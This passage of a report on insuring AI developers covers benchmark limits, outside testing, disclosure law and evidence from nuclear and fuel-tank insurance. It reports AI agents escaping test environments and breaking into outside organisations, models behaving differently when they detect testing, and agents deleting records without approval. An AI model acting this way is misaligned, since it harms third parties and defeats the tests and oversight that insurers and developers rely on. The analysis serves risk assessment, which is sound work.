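Many of the published scores come from benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks used to compare models. Gallagher Re argued in a June 2026 analysis that benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss", according to Risk & Insurance. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95 percent on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet about 98 percent on a test of programming. When the best models all score close to 100 percent, an underwriter can't use the scores to tell a safer developer from a riskier one. Some models were also trained on material from the tests, which raises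 their scores without making them more reliable.

Harder benchmarks would separate the models again, but they would still mostly measure ability. A model that answers more science questions correctly isn't necessarily less likely to delete a client's files. It may even be more dangerous if somebody misuses it. In *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods* (Mixides, 2026), Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's head of cyber security, says insurers need to know how models fail, how often, and whether many clients' models could fail together.

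Outside evaluations avoid some of these problems because the developer doesn't assess its own model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Mythos model and published its finding that the model was very good at offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic had released Mythos only to selected partners because of these abilities, so the institute needed Anthropic's cooperation to test it.

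Gallagher Re considers this kind of restricted release a serious problem for insurers. Pocock says that if a model "cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced". Gallagher Re earns money by arranging reinsurance, so it benefits when insurers feel confident enough to sell cover. His statement is also too strong for Anthropic's own insurer, which could ask to become one of the selected partners before offering a policy. It applies better to the insurer of a hospital that somebody might attack with Mythos, since that insurer has nothing to offer Anthropic in exchange for access.

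The restriction may not have protected anyone for long either. The institute found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same tests. The hospital's insurer could learn something about the danger by studying GPT-5.5, though similar scores don't mean the two models would fail in the same ways or have equally good safeguards.

**Running its own tests** gives an insurer the most control and needn't be expensive. Gallagher Re reports that running a broad set of benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under \$5,000. Tests designed around an insurer's concerns would cost more.

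Suppose the underwriter sets up imaginary accounting firms and gives the agent 1,000 tasks that involve deleting records. If the agent asks for approval every time, the underwriter can be 95 percent confident that it skips approval less than 0.3 percent of the time. That could still mean 3,000 unapproved deletions a year if clients give it a million such tasks. Running 100,000 tests with the same result would lower that figure to about 30, but nobody can build up a record of catastrophes faster by running tests.

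These numbers hold only if the agent behaves in the tests as it does at work. Some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. An agent that recognises the firms as fake might ask for approval in the tests and skip it with real clients, and running another 100,000 tests with the same firms wouldn't reveal this. The underwriter could make the firms more realistic or look at what the agent did for real clients, but the records of that work belong to the developer and its clients.

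The underwriter also has to test the right version. Asaka points out that AI systems keep changing, which makes it hard to choose when to assess them. If the insurer tests the accounting agent in January, the developer might replace the model behind it in March, when the policy still has ten months to run. No set of tests can cover everything that users might ask a general-purpose model to do.

### What a renewing underwriter could have known in 2026

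Incidents are valuable evidence because they show how a model behaved in the real world. But in 2026, some of the most important incidents became known months after they happened.

Suppose an underwriter renewed a large developer's policy on July 1, 2026. By then, Anthropic's models had broken into outside organisations during badly configured cybersecurity tests dating back to April, and a June incident had involved access to an Australian Medicare portal. The underwriter could have read every public document about both developers' models and found nothing about either incident.

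OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An underwriter renewing OpenAI's policy on July 17 could have known about the attack without knowing that OpenAI was involved. If the underwriter had asked whether OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone, OpenAI could have truthfully said that it didn't know of any such attack.

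Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported the next day. An underwriter who renewed Anthropic's policy on July 1 would have been committed to the price for another 11 months. The Australian government did not receive a report of the Medicare incident until September.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it three days after the attack ended, while Anthropic's first test incident took at least three months to become public. Victims may have less reason than developers to keep quiet, which would explain the difference, but a few cases can't establish that. A developer may also have good reasons to wait, such as warning the victims and fixing the problem before anyone can copy the attack. The date of a disclosure also doesn't show when the developer found out.

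Victims can only disclose attacks they notice. Hugging Face is a technology company with people who watch for intruders, but a small business might never realise that an AI agent had been in its systems, or might mistake it for an ordinary criminal. The incidents an underwriter can find without the developer's help will therefore tend to be those whose victims were able to recognise what had happened.

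### Insuring an agreed error rate

Munich Re has sold cover for AI errors since the end of 2018, long before insurers had the current incidents to study. According to Carrier Management, its aiSure policies cover companies that make or use an AI system if the system fails or performs worse than agreed. Munich Re's experts examine the system and use its error rate to set the price.

Suppose a bank wants to use an AI tool that checks mortgage applications for missing or false information. The insurer gives the tool 10,000 old applications for which people already know the right answers. The tool gets 150 wrong, an error rate of 1.5 percent. With a sample this large, the insurer can be fairly sure that the true rate on similar applications is between about 1.3 and 1.7 percent.

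The insurer and the bank then agree that the policy will pay \$5,000 for each error above a 2 percent error rate over a year. If the tool checks 50,000 applications that year and gets 1,500 wrong, that is 500 more than the agreed 1,000, and the insurer pays \$2.5 million. Some of Munich Re's policies work in a broadly similar way, paying for a financial loss caused by an AI failure without anyone having to bring a legal claim.

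The insurer doesn't need to know why the tool makes mistakes. Frank Schmid, chief technology officer of the reinsurer Gen Re, argues in the Geneva Association report that people can check an AI application by how well it predicts, without understanding how it works inside. For this, the insurer needs a large set of past cases with known answers, and future cases that look like them. If a recession changes who applies for mortgages, the error rate may rise, which is part of the risk the insurer has agreed to take.

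Armilla has also assessed AI models and offered warranties on their performance since late 2023, with backing from reinsurers including Swiss Re. These products show that an insurer can price AI risk from its own measurements, whereas most cyber insurers relied on questionnaires.

An insurer could offer similar cover for some of the accounting agent's work. It could test how often the agent puts an invoice in the wrong category, because an accountant can say what the right category was. Many other requests have no single right answer, so there would be no agreed way to count the errors.

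An average error rate is also a poor guide to the risk of disaster. Suppose an agent completes a million tasks correctly, then breaks into another company's computers on the next one. Its error rate is about one in a million, far lower than any policy would require, but that one error could cost more than all the mistakes a mortgage tool ever makes.

### Building a price from causes

When insurers lack claims data, they can estimate each step that would have to happen before a loss. They already do this for hurricanes. Specialists simulate thousands of storms, including ones worse than any on record, and estimate how much damage each would do to the buildings an insurer covers. The Geneva Association considers simulation promising for AI too, and urges insurers to begin with scenarios and trial products instead of waiting for perfect data.

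The underwriter might start by assuming that the accounting agent proposes a million deletions a year. If one in 10,000 is a mistake, 100 are wrong. Suppose the people who approve deletions catch 90 of them, and the clients restore eight of the remaining ten from backups. The other two clients lose their records for good, at \$200,000 each, so the expected loss is \$400,000 a year.

The underwriter can then see which safeguard matters most. If tired employees catch only half of the wrong deletions, 50 get through, clients can't restore ten of them, and the expected loss rises to \$2 million. So the insurer has a reason to care whether employees read the requests they approve, and it could offer a discount to a developer whose approval screen makes mistakes easier to spot.

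The insurer could measure some of these numbers itself. It could test how often the agent proposes a wrong deletion. With a few clients' permission, the insurer could also mix some obviously wrong requests in with the real ones and count how many the employees approve. But it would have to get the number of deletions from the developer's records and the state of the backups from the clients.

Multiplying the steps also works only for mistakes that happen separately. A faulty update might switch off the approval step at every accounting firm on the same day, so the underwriter would need another scenario for losses that affect many clients at once.

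A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is much harder to model from outside. The underwriter would need to know how many risky tests the developer runs, how often agents try to get out, how often the containment fails and what the resulting damage would cost. An outsider could reasonably estimate the cost from past hacks, but the other three numbers come from inside the developer. If each of the four numbers could be off by a factor of three, the estimated loss could be off by a factor of up to 81.

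Hurricane modellers know a lot about how wind damages buildings and can check their simulations against records of many storms. A similar model of AI risk might look just as precise but be based mostly on guesses. The underwriter could still use it to decide which questions to ask the developer, and a developer that refused to answer could expect to pay a higher premium.

Pocock warns that insurers without better evaluations may treat a developer's size and reputation as signs that it is safe (Mixides). If they do, the best-known developers would get the lowest premiums without having to show an underwriter evidence that they are safe. Trout suggested nearly the opposite, that a developer should pay more as it deploys its models more widely.

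## Whether the law of disclosure makes developers truthful

An underwriter has to trust much of what a developer tells it, but a developer that misleads its underwriter can lose its cover. The rule is much older than AI. In 1759 George Carter, the governor of a British fort on Sumatra, arranged insurance in London against the fort's capture by a European enemy. The French captured it in 1760, and the underwriter, Charles Boehm, refused to pay because Carter hadn't told him how weak the fort was.

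In *Carter v Boehm* (1766), Lord Mansfield, the chief justice, reasoned that a policyholder usually knows facts the underwriter doesn't, so neither side may hide what it knows from the other. Lawyers call this the duty of utmost good faith. Carter, the policyholder, won anyway, because Boehm knew he was insuring the governor of a fort and had asked him nothing about its condition. In a work also titled *Carter v Boehm*, Pearson finds it ironic that the modern standard for disclosure comes from a policy so unlike those British insurers normally sold.

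The Marine Insurance Act 1906 turned Mansfield's principle into detailed rules, which courts also applied to other kinds of insurance. A business had to volunteer every material fact it knew, meaning any fact that would influence a careful insurer's decision to offer cover or its terms. If the business left one out, the insurer could treat the policy as if it had never existed (avoidance) and pay nothing. A business could lose a \$50 million claim because it had honestly failed to mention a fact that would have added \$50,000 to its premium.

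### Fair presentation

The UK's *Insurance Act 2015* replaced these rules for business policies. It applies to policies under UK law that a business has bought, renewed or changed since August 12, 2016, according to Marsh (2016). An American developer comes under the Act if it buys a policy governed by English law.

Before buying insurance, the policyholder must make a "fair presentation of the risk". It has to disclose every material circumstance it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a careful insurer that it should ask for more. A developer's statements of fact, such as "the agent asked before deleting records in all 1,000 tests", have to be substantially correct, while its statements of belief, such as "we expect the agent to ask before deleting records", only have to be sincere.

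The presentation also has to be clear. According to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, this rules out both "data dumps" and overly brief or cryptic accounts. A developer therefore can't hand over millions of pages of logs and later claim to have disclosed a problem recorded somewhere in them.

Unless the insurer asks, the policyholder doesn't have to disclose facts that lower the risk, or facts the insurer already knows or should know, including common knowledge. An insurer that sold OpenAI a policy in October 2026 would have little basis to complain that it wasn't told about the attack on Hugging Face, though unpublished details might still be material.

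Under the Act, what a developer's senior managers and whoever arranges its insurance know counts as the company's knowledge. The company also ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would reveal, including information held by outsiders such as its broker. If a manager suspects that an agent escaped from a test and deliberately avoids finding out, the law treats the manager as knowing.

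### Recovering 40 percent of a claim

An insurer gets a remedy only if it can show that it would have refused the policy, or offered different terms, had it received a fair presentation. The remedy then depends on how blameworthy the policyholder was and what the insurer would have done. Suppose the accounting agent's developer paid \$4 million for its \$50 million policy and then has an accident that would use up the whole limit. A schedule to the Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, leads to these results:

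| What the insurer shows | What it pays | What happens to the \$4 million premium |
|---|---|---|
| The developer broke the duty deliberately or recklessly | Nothing | The insurer keeps it |
| The developer made an honest or careless mistake, and the insurer would have refused to cover it | Nothing | The insurer returns it |
| The developer made an honest or careless mistake, and the insurer would have excluded one model | Nothing if that model caused the accident, otherwise \$50 million | The insurer keeps it |
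| The developer made an honest or careless mistake, and the insurer would have charged \$10 million | \$20 million | The insurer keeps it |

The insurer pays the same share of the claim as the developer paid of the premium it should have paid. The developer paid \$4 million instead of \$10 million, or 40 percent, so the insurer pays \$20 million of the \$50 million claim. In the earlier example of an \$80 million accident, the developer would already have paid the \$5 million retention and the \$25 million above the limit. It now pays another \$30 million, for a total of \$60 million.

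This is fairer than avoidance, but it isn't much of a penalty. An honest developer would have paid \$10 million for \$50 million of cover, and the careless developer paid \$4 million for what turned out to be \$20 million, so the rate is 20 cents per dollar of cover in both cases. The careless developer has in effect bought a smaller policy at the correct price, and a company with billions in the bank might have been happy with that policy from the start.

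Lying is riskier, since the developer can lose the whole claim, but the average loss is close to the saving in premium. Suppose the correct premium of \$10 million includes a 50 percent loading, so the insurer expects to pay an average of \$6.7 million a year in claims. A developer that lies saves \$6 million in premium. If the insurer always discovers the lie after a claim, the developer loses an average of \$6.7 million a year in payouts, slightly more than it saved. If the insurer misses one lie in five, the average loss falls to \$5.3 million and the lie saves money. Lying to an insurer can also be fraud, which gives most executives a stronger reason to avoid it than the financial loss does.

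The remedy also depends on what premium the insurer would have charged had it known the correct facts. An insurer of delivery vans can run those facts through its pricing software and show the court the result, but the few insurers willing to sell catastrophe cover to large AI developers set prices largely by judgement. If the insurer says it would have charged \$10 million and the developer says \$5 million, the disagreement could determine whether the insurer owes \$20 million or \$40 million. Weightmans, a British law firm, warned that policyholders might challenge insurers' pricing models for this reason.

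A policyholder can also negotiate this remedy out of the contract. Airmic, which represents British corporate insurance buyers, drafted a clause under which the policyholder pays the missing premium instead of taking a cut in its claim. Under this clause, the accounting agent's developer would pay \$6 million and recover the full \$50 million. A developer with this clause has almost nothing to lose from a careless answer, because it pays the missing premium only if it has a claim and the insurer finds the mistake.

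### Honest mistakes and silence in American law

US states write most insurance law. New York defines a misrepresentation as a false statement of past or present fact that an applicant makes to persuade the insurer to issue a policy (New York State Senate's *Representations by the insured*). The insurer can rescind the policy only if the misstatement was material, meaning that the insurer would have refused "to make such contract" had it known the truth. The insurer must also have relied on the statement, according to the law firm Rivkin Radler's *Recissions Based on ‘Material Misrepresentations’ Can Help Combat Fraud*.

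New York State courts ask whether the insurer would have issued "the same policy", and accept its underwriting manuals, bulletins and rules as evidence. On that wording, an insurer that would have charged \$10 million could argue that it would not have issued the policy it sold for \$4 million. If it won, it would pay nothing, whereas under the British formula it would pay 40 percent of the claim.

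The insurer still has to prove its case. In 2024 a federal judge in New York refused to let Travelers rescind a building contractor's policy without a trial, because Travelers hadn't shown that the contractor's misstatements about its work were material (Mealey's *Judgment Denied In Travelers’ Suit Seeking To Rescind Insured Contractor’s Policy* (2024)). In a California case described by IRMI, an insurance publisher, the underwriter's own evidence was enough because nobody contradicted it.

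An honest mistake is no defence in either state. Barclay Damon's *Policy Void for Innocent Material Misrepresentation in Application* (2008) describes a New York appeal court reaffirming this after a lower court ruled otherwise. In a judgment collected by SCOCAL, California's Supreme Court also held that an insurer doesn't need to show intent to deceive.

California and New York differ on whether facts must be volunteered. The *2010 California Code* requires each side to disclose any fact it knows that is material, or that it believes is material, if the other side has no means of finding it out. An insurer can rescind the policy over even an unintentional failure to do so, and PrelicenseTraining's August 2026 copy of the *California Insurance Code* has the same rule. New York's statute concerns statements, so on its wording an insurer that never asked about a fact has a much weaker case,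 unless leaving the fact out made something else in the application false.

The Californian duty suits an insurer of AI developers well, since so much of what matters happens inside the company. But it doesn't cover facts the insurer could find out for itself. If a public version of the accounting agent sometimes skips approval, the developer could argue that it didn't have to disclose this because the insurer was free to test the agent. It couldn't argue that about an escape during an internal test.

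### Two applicants that answered yes

International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance in March 2022. Its president signed a statement about multi-factor authentication. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers said ICS had claimed to require it for email, remote access and server access, among other things. Travelers issued a \$1 million policy in April, and criminals attacked ICS's server with ransomware in May.

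Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used multi-factor authentication only on its firewall. It sued in July to rescind the policy, in what may have been one of the first cases of its kind (Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022)). Seven weeks later, the two sides jointly asked the court to rescind the policy, and each paid its own legal fees. They agreed that "no insurance coverage shall be available to any person or entity", Insurance Journal reported that August.

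Because ICS gave in, no judge had to decide whether its answers were false or how much they mattered. Before Travelers sold the policy, ICS had told it about a ransomware attack in December 2020, in which the hackers got in with an administrator's username and password. Multi-factor authentication is designed to stop that kind of break-in, so Travelers had a good reason to check the answer instead of just accepting it.

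Cottage Health, a Californian hospital network, fought back. Between October and December 2013 the records of about 32,500 of its patients were open to anyone on the internet. Its insurer, Columbia Casualty, set out its side in a *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016). Cottage had filled in a "Risk Control Self Assessment" when it applied:

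| What Cottage told Columbia | What Columbia says it found |
|---|---|
| It replaced factory default settings | Default settings had allowed anonymous access since someone first installed the server's operating system |
| It checked for security patches weekly and installed them within 30 days | Some software was so old that patches no longer existed |
| It could detect unauthorized access | It had no vulnerability scanner |
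| It reassessed its security risks at least yearly | It didn't regularly assess risks, and reviewed its security policies every three years |

These are allegations, and some are stronger than others. If Columbia is right about the default settings, they directly contradict Cottage's answer. The missing scanner is weaker evidence, because a vulnerability scanner looks for weaknesses rather than intruders, and a hospital can detect intruders by other means.

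Columbia paid the patients' \$4.125 million settlement, more than \$860,000 for responding to the breach and more than \$168,000 in defence costs. It reserved the right to recover all of it, then sued Cottage for the money. A court dismissed that first suit in July 2015 because Columbia had skipped the mediation or arbitration that its own policy required (Mintz's *Federal Court Dismisses (Without Prejudice) CNA’s Cyber Insurance Lawsuit* (2015)). The ruling did not address the central dispute (Business Insurance, 2015).

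Mediation failed, and Columbia sued again in May 2016. The federal court paused the new case because of a parallel one in state court, and Columbia appealed the pause (Sistrunk (2017), in *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). Mealey's (2017) reported that in September 2017, nearly four years after the breach, Columbia was still arguing that the federal court should hear the case. After such a long wait to recover its money, an insurer might decide that checking the answers beforehand would have been cheaper.

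Columbia could also point to an exclusion in Cottage's policy for losses arising from any failure to "continuously implement" the safeguards listed in the application. Cottage could have answered every question correctly in September and still lost its cover by letting a safeguard lapse in October. The exclusion didn't apply if an employee got around a safeguard through negligence, or deliberately but without permission.

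### A failed test and an escape

Suppose the accounting agent's developer tells its insurer that "the agent passed our safety evaluations before release" but leaves out two events. In one test, the agent deleted records without asking for approval, and engineers adjusted it and reran the test until it passed. In a separate security test, the agent broke out of its isolated environment and reached another company's server. After the developer's \$80 million accident, the insurer finds both events in the records.

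Whether the failed test was material depends on how many tests the developer ran. If an agent fails a test half the time, a developer that runs the test five times has a 97 percent chance of at least one pass to report. An underwriter who learned about the other four runs would judge the agent very differently. But if the agent failed once, the engineers fixed the cause, and it then passed 1,000 times in a row, a careful underwriter might not change the price.

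The escape looks material on almost any view, since AI agents broke into several outside organisations in 2026. The insurer would still have to prove what it would have done had it known of the escape, and many insurers have no manual that mentions escaped agents. In New York, an insurer with a written rule against covering any developer with an uncontained escape in the past year would have a much easier case than one relying on an underwriter's memory. The insurer could also show more easily that the escape mattered if the agent later broke into a client's computers than if it corrupted some accounts, though materiality concerns the insurer's decision to sell the policy, not the cause of the accident.

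The next dispute would be over whether the company knew about the escape. Under the UK Act, an engineer's knowledge isn't automatically the company's. If the engineer told the head of safety, and the head of safety has a significant say in how the company runs its activities, the company probably knew. If the engineer only recorded the escape in the incident log, a reasonable search would have found it, because asking the safety team about incidents is an obvious step before applying for insurance.

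A harder case is an escape that no person noticed, recorded among millions of logs of what agents did. Nobody would expect a hospital to read millions of computer logs before filling in an insurance form, but a court might expect more of an AI developer because it sells software that can read them.

The outcome also depends on **what the insurer asked**. The developer's statement that the agent passed is literally true, since it passed in the end. In California and under the UK Act, the developer should probably have disclosed the escape even if the insurer didn't ask about it. In New York, the developer could say that nobody asked, and the insurer would have to argue that the statement was false because it left out the other runs.

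An insurer can avoid most of this trouble by asking a precise question. An American surgery centre's renewal application asked whether the licence of any physician there "had been restricted, revoked or suspended in the last five years". The centre answered no, although a medical board had restricted one doctor's licence, and a court let the insurer rescind the policy (*Insurer Entitled to Rescission for Insured’s Misrepresentations on Renewal Application*). An insurer could ask a developer whether any of its agents has reached a system outside its test environment in the past two years, even if no one was harmed. If one had, answering no would be false in every jurisdiction.

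### A new model in March

The duty to disclose mostly applies before the sale. Suppose the developer buys its policy in January and replaces the model behind the agent in March. The UK Act doesn't require it to tell the insurer about the new model, because it made its fair presentation in January, though the policy may require it to.

Some AI policies cover only a named model, as the Bloomberg Law article on policy wordings explains, so a developer that wants cover for a new model has to ask the insurer to add it. The duty of disclosure then applies again, but the developer has to disclose only changes in risk that are relevant to the requested change in the policy, according to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*. It would have to disclose an escape by the new model, but might not have to disclose an old problem with an unrelated product.

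If the developer carelessly left out the escape and the insurer would have refused to add the model had it known, the policy continues as if the model had never been added, so the old model is still covered. If the developer deliberately hid the escape, the insurer can end the policy from the date the model was added and keep the premium.

California applies the same disclosure rules to a change in a policy as to a new one. California also lets the insurer rescind a policy from the moment a promise in the application becomes false (Justia). A developer that promised in January to keep human approval switched on but switched it off in May could lose its cover from May onward.

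### What the threat is worth

Travelers and Columbia both investigated their clients' answers after a security failure had already led to a claim. Insurers have most reason to look then, as the title of Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* suggests. If \$10 million is the right price for the developer's \$50 million policy, and every accident uses up the limit, the developer has about a 13 percent chance of a claim each year. In years without a claim, nobody is likely to check whether the application was true.

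The threat of cancellation can still make people careful when they fill in the form. The ICS president who signed the application also signed the agreement to cancel the policy, and Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application* predicted that buyers of cyber insurance would remember the case for a long time. Lockton has reason to stress the danger, because it is a broker and brokers help clients fill in these forms. But a company that depends on its cover has good reason to take the danger seriously.

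OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to lose a \$50 million policy. They may care more about what their customers, investors or regulators would think if an insurer publicly accused them of hiding an escape. The prospect of that accusation would deter them, but it doesn't depend on insurance, because a journalist or a former employee could make the same accusation.

**Rescission can hurt the victims more than the developer.** If the accounting agent's developer has \$10 million in the bank and its insurer rescinds, the accounting firms share \$10 million instead of a possible \$60 million, though they never saw the application and had no chance to correct it. In the surgery centre case, the insurer named the doctor, the centre and the patients suing the doctor as defendants in its own suit. Victims may also have no one else who can pay them. Columbia alleged that the contractor involved in the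 Cottage breach had neither the money nor the insurance to contribute to the settlement.

The law can also reward a developer for not testing. Suppose two developers sell the same agent. One tests whether it can escape, finds that it sometimes can, reports this and pays a higher premium. The other never runs the test and has nothing to report. The UK duty to search covers information that is available to the company, so it does not cover the results of a test that nobody has run. The rule against deliberate ignorance helps only if the insurer can prove that somebody suspected the agent could escape and cancelled the test to avoid confirming it.

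Worries about lawsuits led hacked companies to avoid written incident reports, and disclosure law gives a developer's lawyers a further reason to prefer short ones, because a reasonable search is less likely to find a warning that an engineer never wrote down. This approach is risky, since a developer with no records can't easily show that it made a fair presentation.

### Finding out before the accident

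An insurer can deal with the missing test by asking which tests the developer ran, how many times, and what happened each time. It can refuse cover or charge more if the developer hasn't run the ones that matter. Weil's surcharge for opacity would work this way, making the developer pay for not knowing what a test would have shown, which disclosure law alone would not do.

An insurer can require declarations and promises as well as answers. Cottage had to declare "after inquiry" that its application was complete, which makes it harder for the person signing to plead ignorance. It also had to promise, as a condition of cover, to maintain every safeguard it had listed. An insurer could ask the accounting agent's developer for the same promise about human approval. But a broad promise can give the insurer an excuse not to pay. A developer changes its software every week, and an insurer looking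 for a lapsed safeguard after a \$50 million loss will probably find one. Cottage's policy addressed this by letting Cottage replace a safeguard with one at least as effective.

A duty to report changes would deal with the new model in March. Cottage's application had one, but it ended when Columbia issued the policy. An insurer of AI developers would want the duty to run all year and to name the events that trigger it, such as a new model, an escape from a test environment or the removal of an approval step. The insurer would also need staff who can read the reports and the right to change the price or the terms in response. A developer that releases a new model every two months may not agree to renegotiate its insurance six times a year.

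The right to inspect test records would let the insurer discover a false answer while the policy is running, before anyone gets hurt. But inspection carries a legal risk for the insurer. Under the UK Act, an insurer that didn't ask about a fact can't complain that the developer failed to mention it if the insurer should already have known it. The insurer is expected to know relevant information that it holds and that is readily available to the underwriter. An insurer that copies the developer's incident log and files it unread may therefore lose the right to complain that the developer didn't mention an escape recorded in the log.

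The law could also protect the victims from the insurer's dispute with the developer, as it does in British motor insurance. Weightmans explains that when a driver hasn't paid a court judgment, section 151 of the Road Traffic Act 1988 can require the insurer to pay the victim, even if the driver's poor disclosure would otherwise reduce the claim. Under a similar rule, the insurer in the accounting agent example would pay the accounting firms its full \$50 million and then try to recover \$30 million from the developer for the underpaid premium. Columbia voluntarily did something similar when it settled with the patients before suing Cottage.

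The insurer could probably recover its \$30 million from a rich developer. If the developer were a start-up that the accident had bankrupted, the insurer would bear the loss that falls on the accounting firms under the present rules. That risk would give it a stronger reason to check the application before selling the policy, because it could no longer rely on finding the lie afterward. It would also charge more, and might refuse to cover start-ups whose answers it couldn't check. Motor insurers can't easily avoid this duty, because British drivers have to buy their cover and insurers want the business, but no insurer has to sell a policy to an AI developer.

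## What insurers have required, and whether accidents fell

Insurers in other industries already inspect their clients, so there is some evidence on whether inspections and safety conditions prevent accidents. Much of it is weaker than it looks, because people who buy insurance differ from people who don't. For example, households with more cover against natural disasters tend to take more precautions, and studies cited by Trout suggest that this is because people who worry more do both. Simply comparing their homes with uninsured ones would therefore credit insurers with precautions that came from the owners' worry.

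Trout concedes that few studies can show whether buying insurance makes cautious or overconfident people much safer. A better study follows the same clients before and after their insurance changes, or compares similar clients whose policies have different terms.

### Inspecting nuclear plants

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) writes all the liability insurance for US nuclear plants, according to a 2021 report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its engineers inspect the plants and use what they find to set an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's basic premium. ANI also gives operators its inspection reports and recommendations, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024).

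*Engineering for Safety*, from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), describes the insurer's engineers looking for problems during a plant's design and construction as well as its operation. *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with an ANI engineering director by the broker WTW, presents such reviews as helping to determine, with little public notice, whether new projects go ahead. WTW earns money from such projects, but the claim is plausible because the law requires nuclear plants to carry liability cover.

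The surcharge alone probably changes little. Suppose a plant pays \$1 million a year for insurance and a poor rating adds 20 percent. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at \$40 per megawatt-hour takes in \$40,000 an hour, so the \$200,000 surcharge equals five hours of revenue. An operator has much more reason to fear losing its insurance.

ANI's ratings seem to reflect real differences in plant safety. According to Trout, they correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that also inspects plants and usually keeps the index private. But ANI says it stays in touch with both organisations to avoid duplicating work, so its engineers may partly be repeating the others' opinions. The correlation also doesn't show that a poor rating ever led an operator to fix anything.

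Insurers may also have judged the danger better than the government did. According to a 1981 study, their premiums implied about one serious accident for every 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one for every 20,000 years. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' rate would mean an accident every four years, and the report's rate one every 200 years. Trout reports that a 1992 study of the accident record found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

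The insurers' figure of one accident per 400 reactor-years fits the later record poorly. The United States had 110 reactors in 1996 and 94 in 2020, or roughly 2,400 reactor-years over that period. At the insurers' rate, about six reactors should have suffered serious core damage, but none did. Either the plants became much safer or the insurers had been too pessimistic.

*The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's trade association, NEI, reports that better equipment and fewer disruptions had cut risk at nuclear plants by a factor of three to seven. It is hard to say how much of this reduction ANI caused. Insurers had already been covering nuclear plants for about 20 years when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. In response, power companies founded INPO and the NRC tightened its rules.

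INPO once got a power company's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by sending warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the NRC. Some of INPO's influence comes from insurers, because a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its members to join INPO. NEIL also has its own nuclear engineers, according to the credit-rating agency AM Best. If NEIL runs short of money, it can charge members ten times their annual premium, so each member has a reason to want the others inspected.

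Every large US nuclear plant has the same liability insurer and the same regulator, so researchers can't compare inspected plants with uninspected ones. Gudgel (2022), in *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety*, instead used case studies of nuclear power, pollution and health-care cybersecurity, and concluded that insurance "can improve" the safety of firms working with new technologies. Case studies can show how an insurer might help, but not how many accidents it prevented. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power*, describes the system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which is probably the fairest description.

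A group of businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, a year after a boiler explosion destroyed the steamboat *Sultana* and killed more than 1,000 people. The company inspected the boilers it insured, and explosions eventually became much rarer. The inspections probably helped, but the history doesn't show by how much, because Massachusetts also passed boiler rules in 1907, American engineers published a national safety code a few years later, and boilermakers switched to better materials.

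### Leaking fuel tanks

Petrol stations provide much better evidence. American stations store fuel in underground tanks, which corrode and leak into the groundwater. Many states set up funds to pay for the cleanup, and these funds rarely charged riskier stations more. When one state closed its fund, station owners had to turn to private insurers, who charged more for riskier stations.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, examined 14 years of records from individual stations and found that the switch to private insurance cut leaks by more than 20 percent. In an earlier version (2009), they estimated that the switch prevented more than 3,000 leaks in one state over eight years, saving over \$400 million in cleanup costs and environmental harm.

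Suppose a leak costs \$130,000 to clean up, and an old steel tank has a 5 percent chance of leaking each year while a new one has a 1 percent chance. The expected cost is \$6,500 a year for the old tank and \$1,300 for the new one. A private insurer that prices by this risk gives the owner a reason to replace the old tank, while a state fund that charges both owners the same does not. Yin and colleagues found that owners did respond to risk-based pricing by closing or replacing leak-prone tanks before they leaked.

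The study compares private insurance with a state fund rather than with no insurance. A fund that pays for every leak and charges everyone the same creates a lot of moral hazard. Private insurers might have done what Abraham and Schwarcz would call damage control, removing some of that moral hazard but still leaving owners less careful than if they had paid for their own leaks.

*Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) gives a reason to think that insurance can also work better than having no cover. A small firm can escape a fine for a leak by going bankrupt, but an insurer collects its premium before the leak, when the firm can still pay. This advantage matters much less for a developer as rich as Anthropic than for a family-owned petrol station.

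Other changes could also have affected the leak rate. Federal rules gave owners until the end of 1998 to upgrade or close substandard tanks, so the estimate is reliable only to the extent that it separates the effect of that deadline from the effect of the change in insurance. Trout counts tank leaks among the catastrophic risks that insurers reduce, but the savings in the study average only about \$130,000 a leak. A loss of that size could ruin a small station, but it is closer in scale to an accounting firm losing its records than to an AI catastrophe.

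More than 30 states still had assurance funds when the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* summarised the research. The result is a good argument for those states to charge by risk. It also supports charging AI developers by risk, if insurers can find information that indicates risk as well as a tank's age and material do.

### Drivers, polluters and company directors

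Some American car insurers offer drivers a possible discount for letting the insurer monitor their driving. According to Trout, a 2021 study by Jin and Vasserman found that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and that the volunteers then became 30 percent safer.

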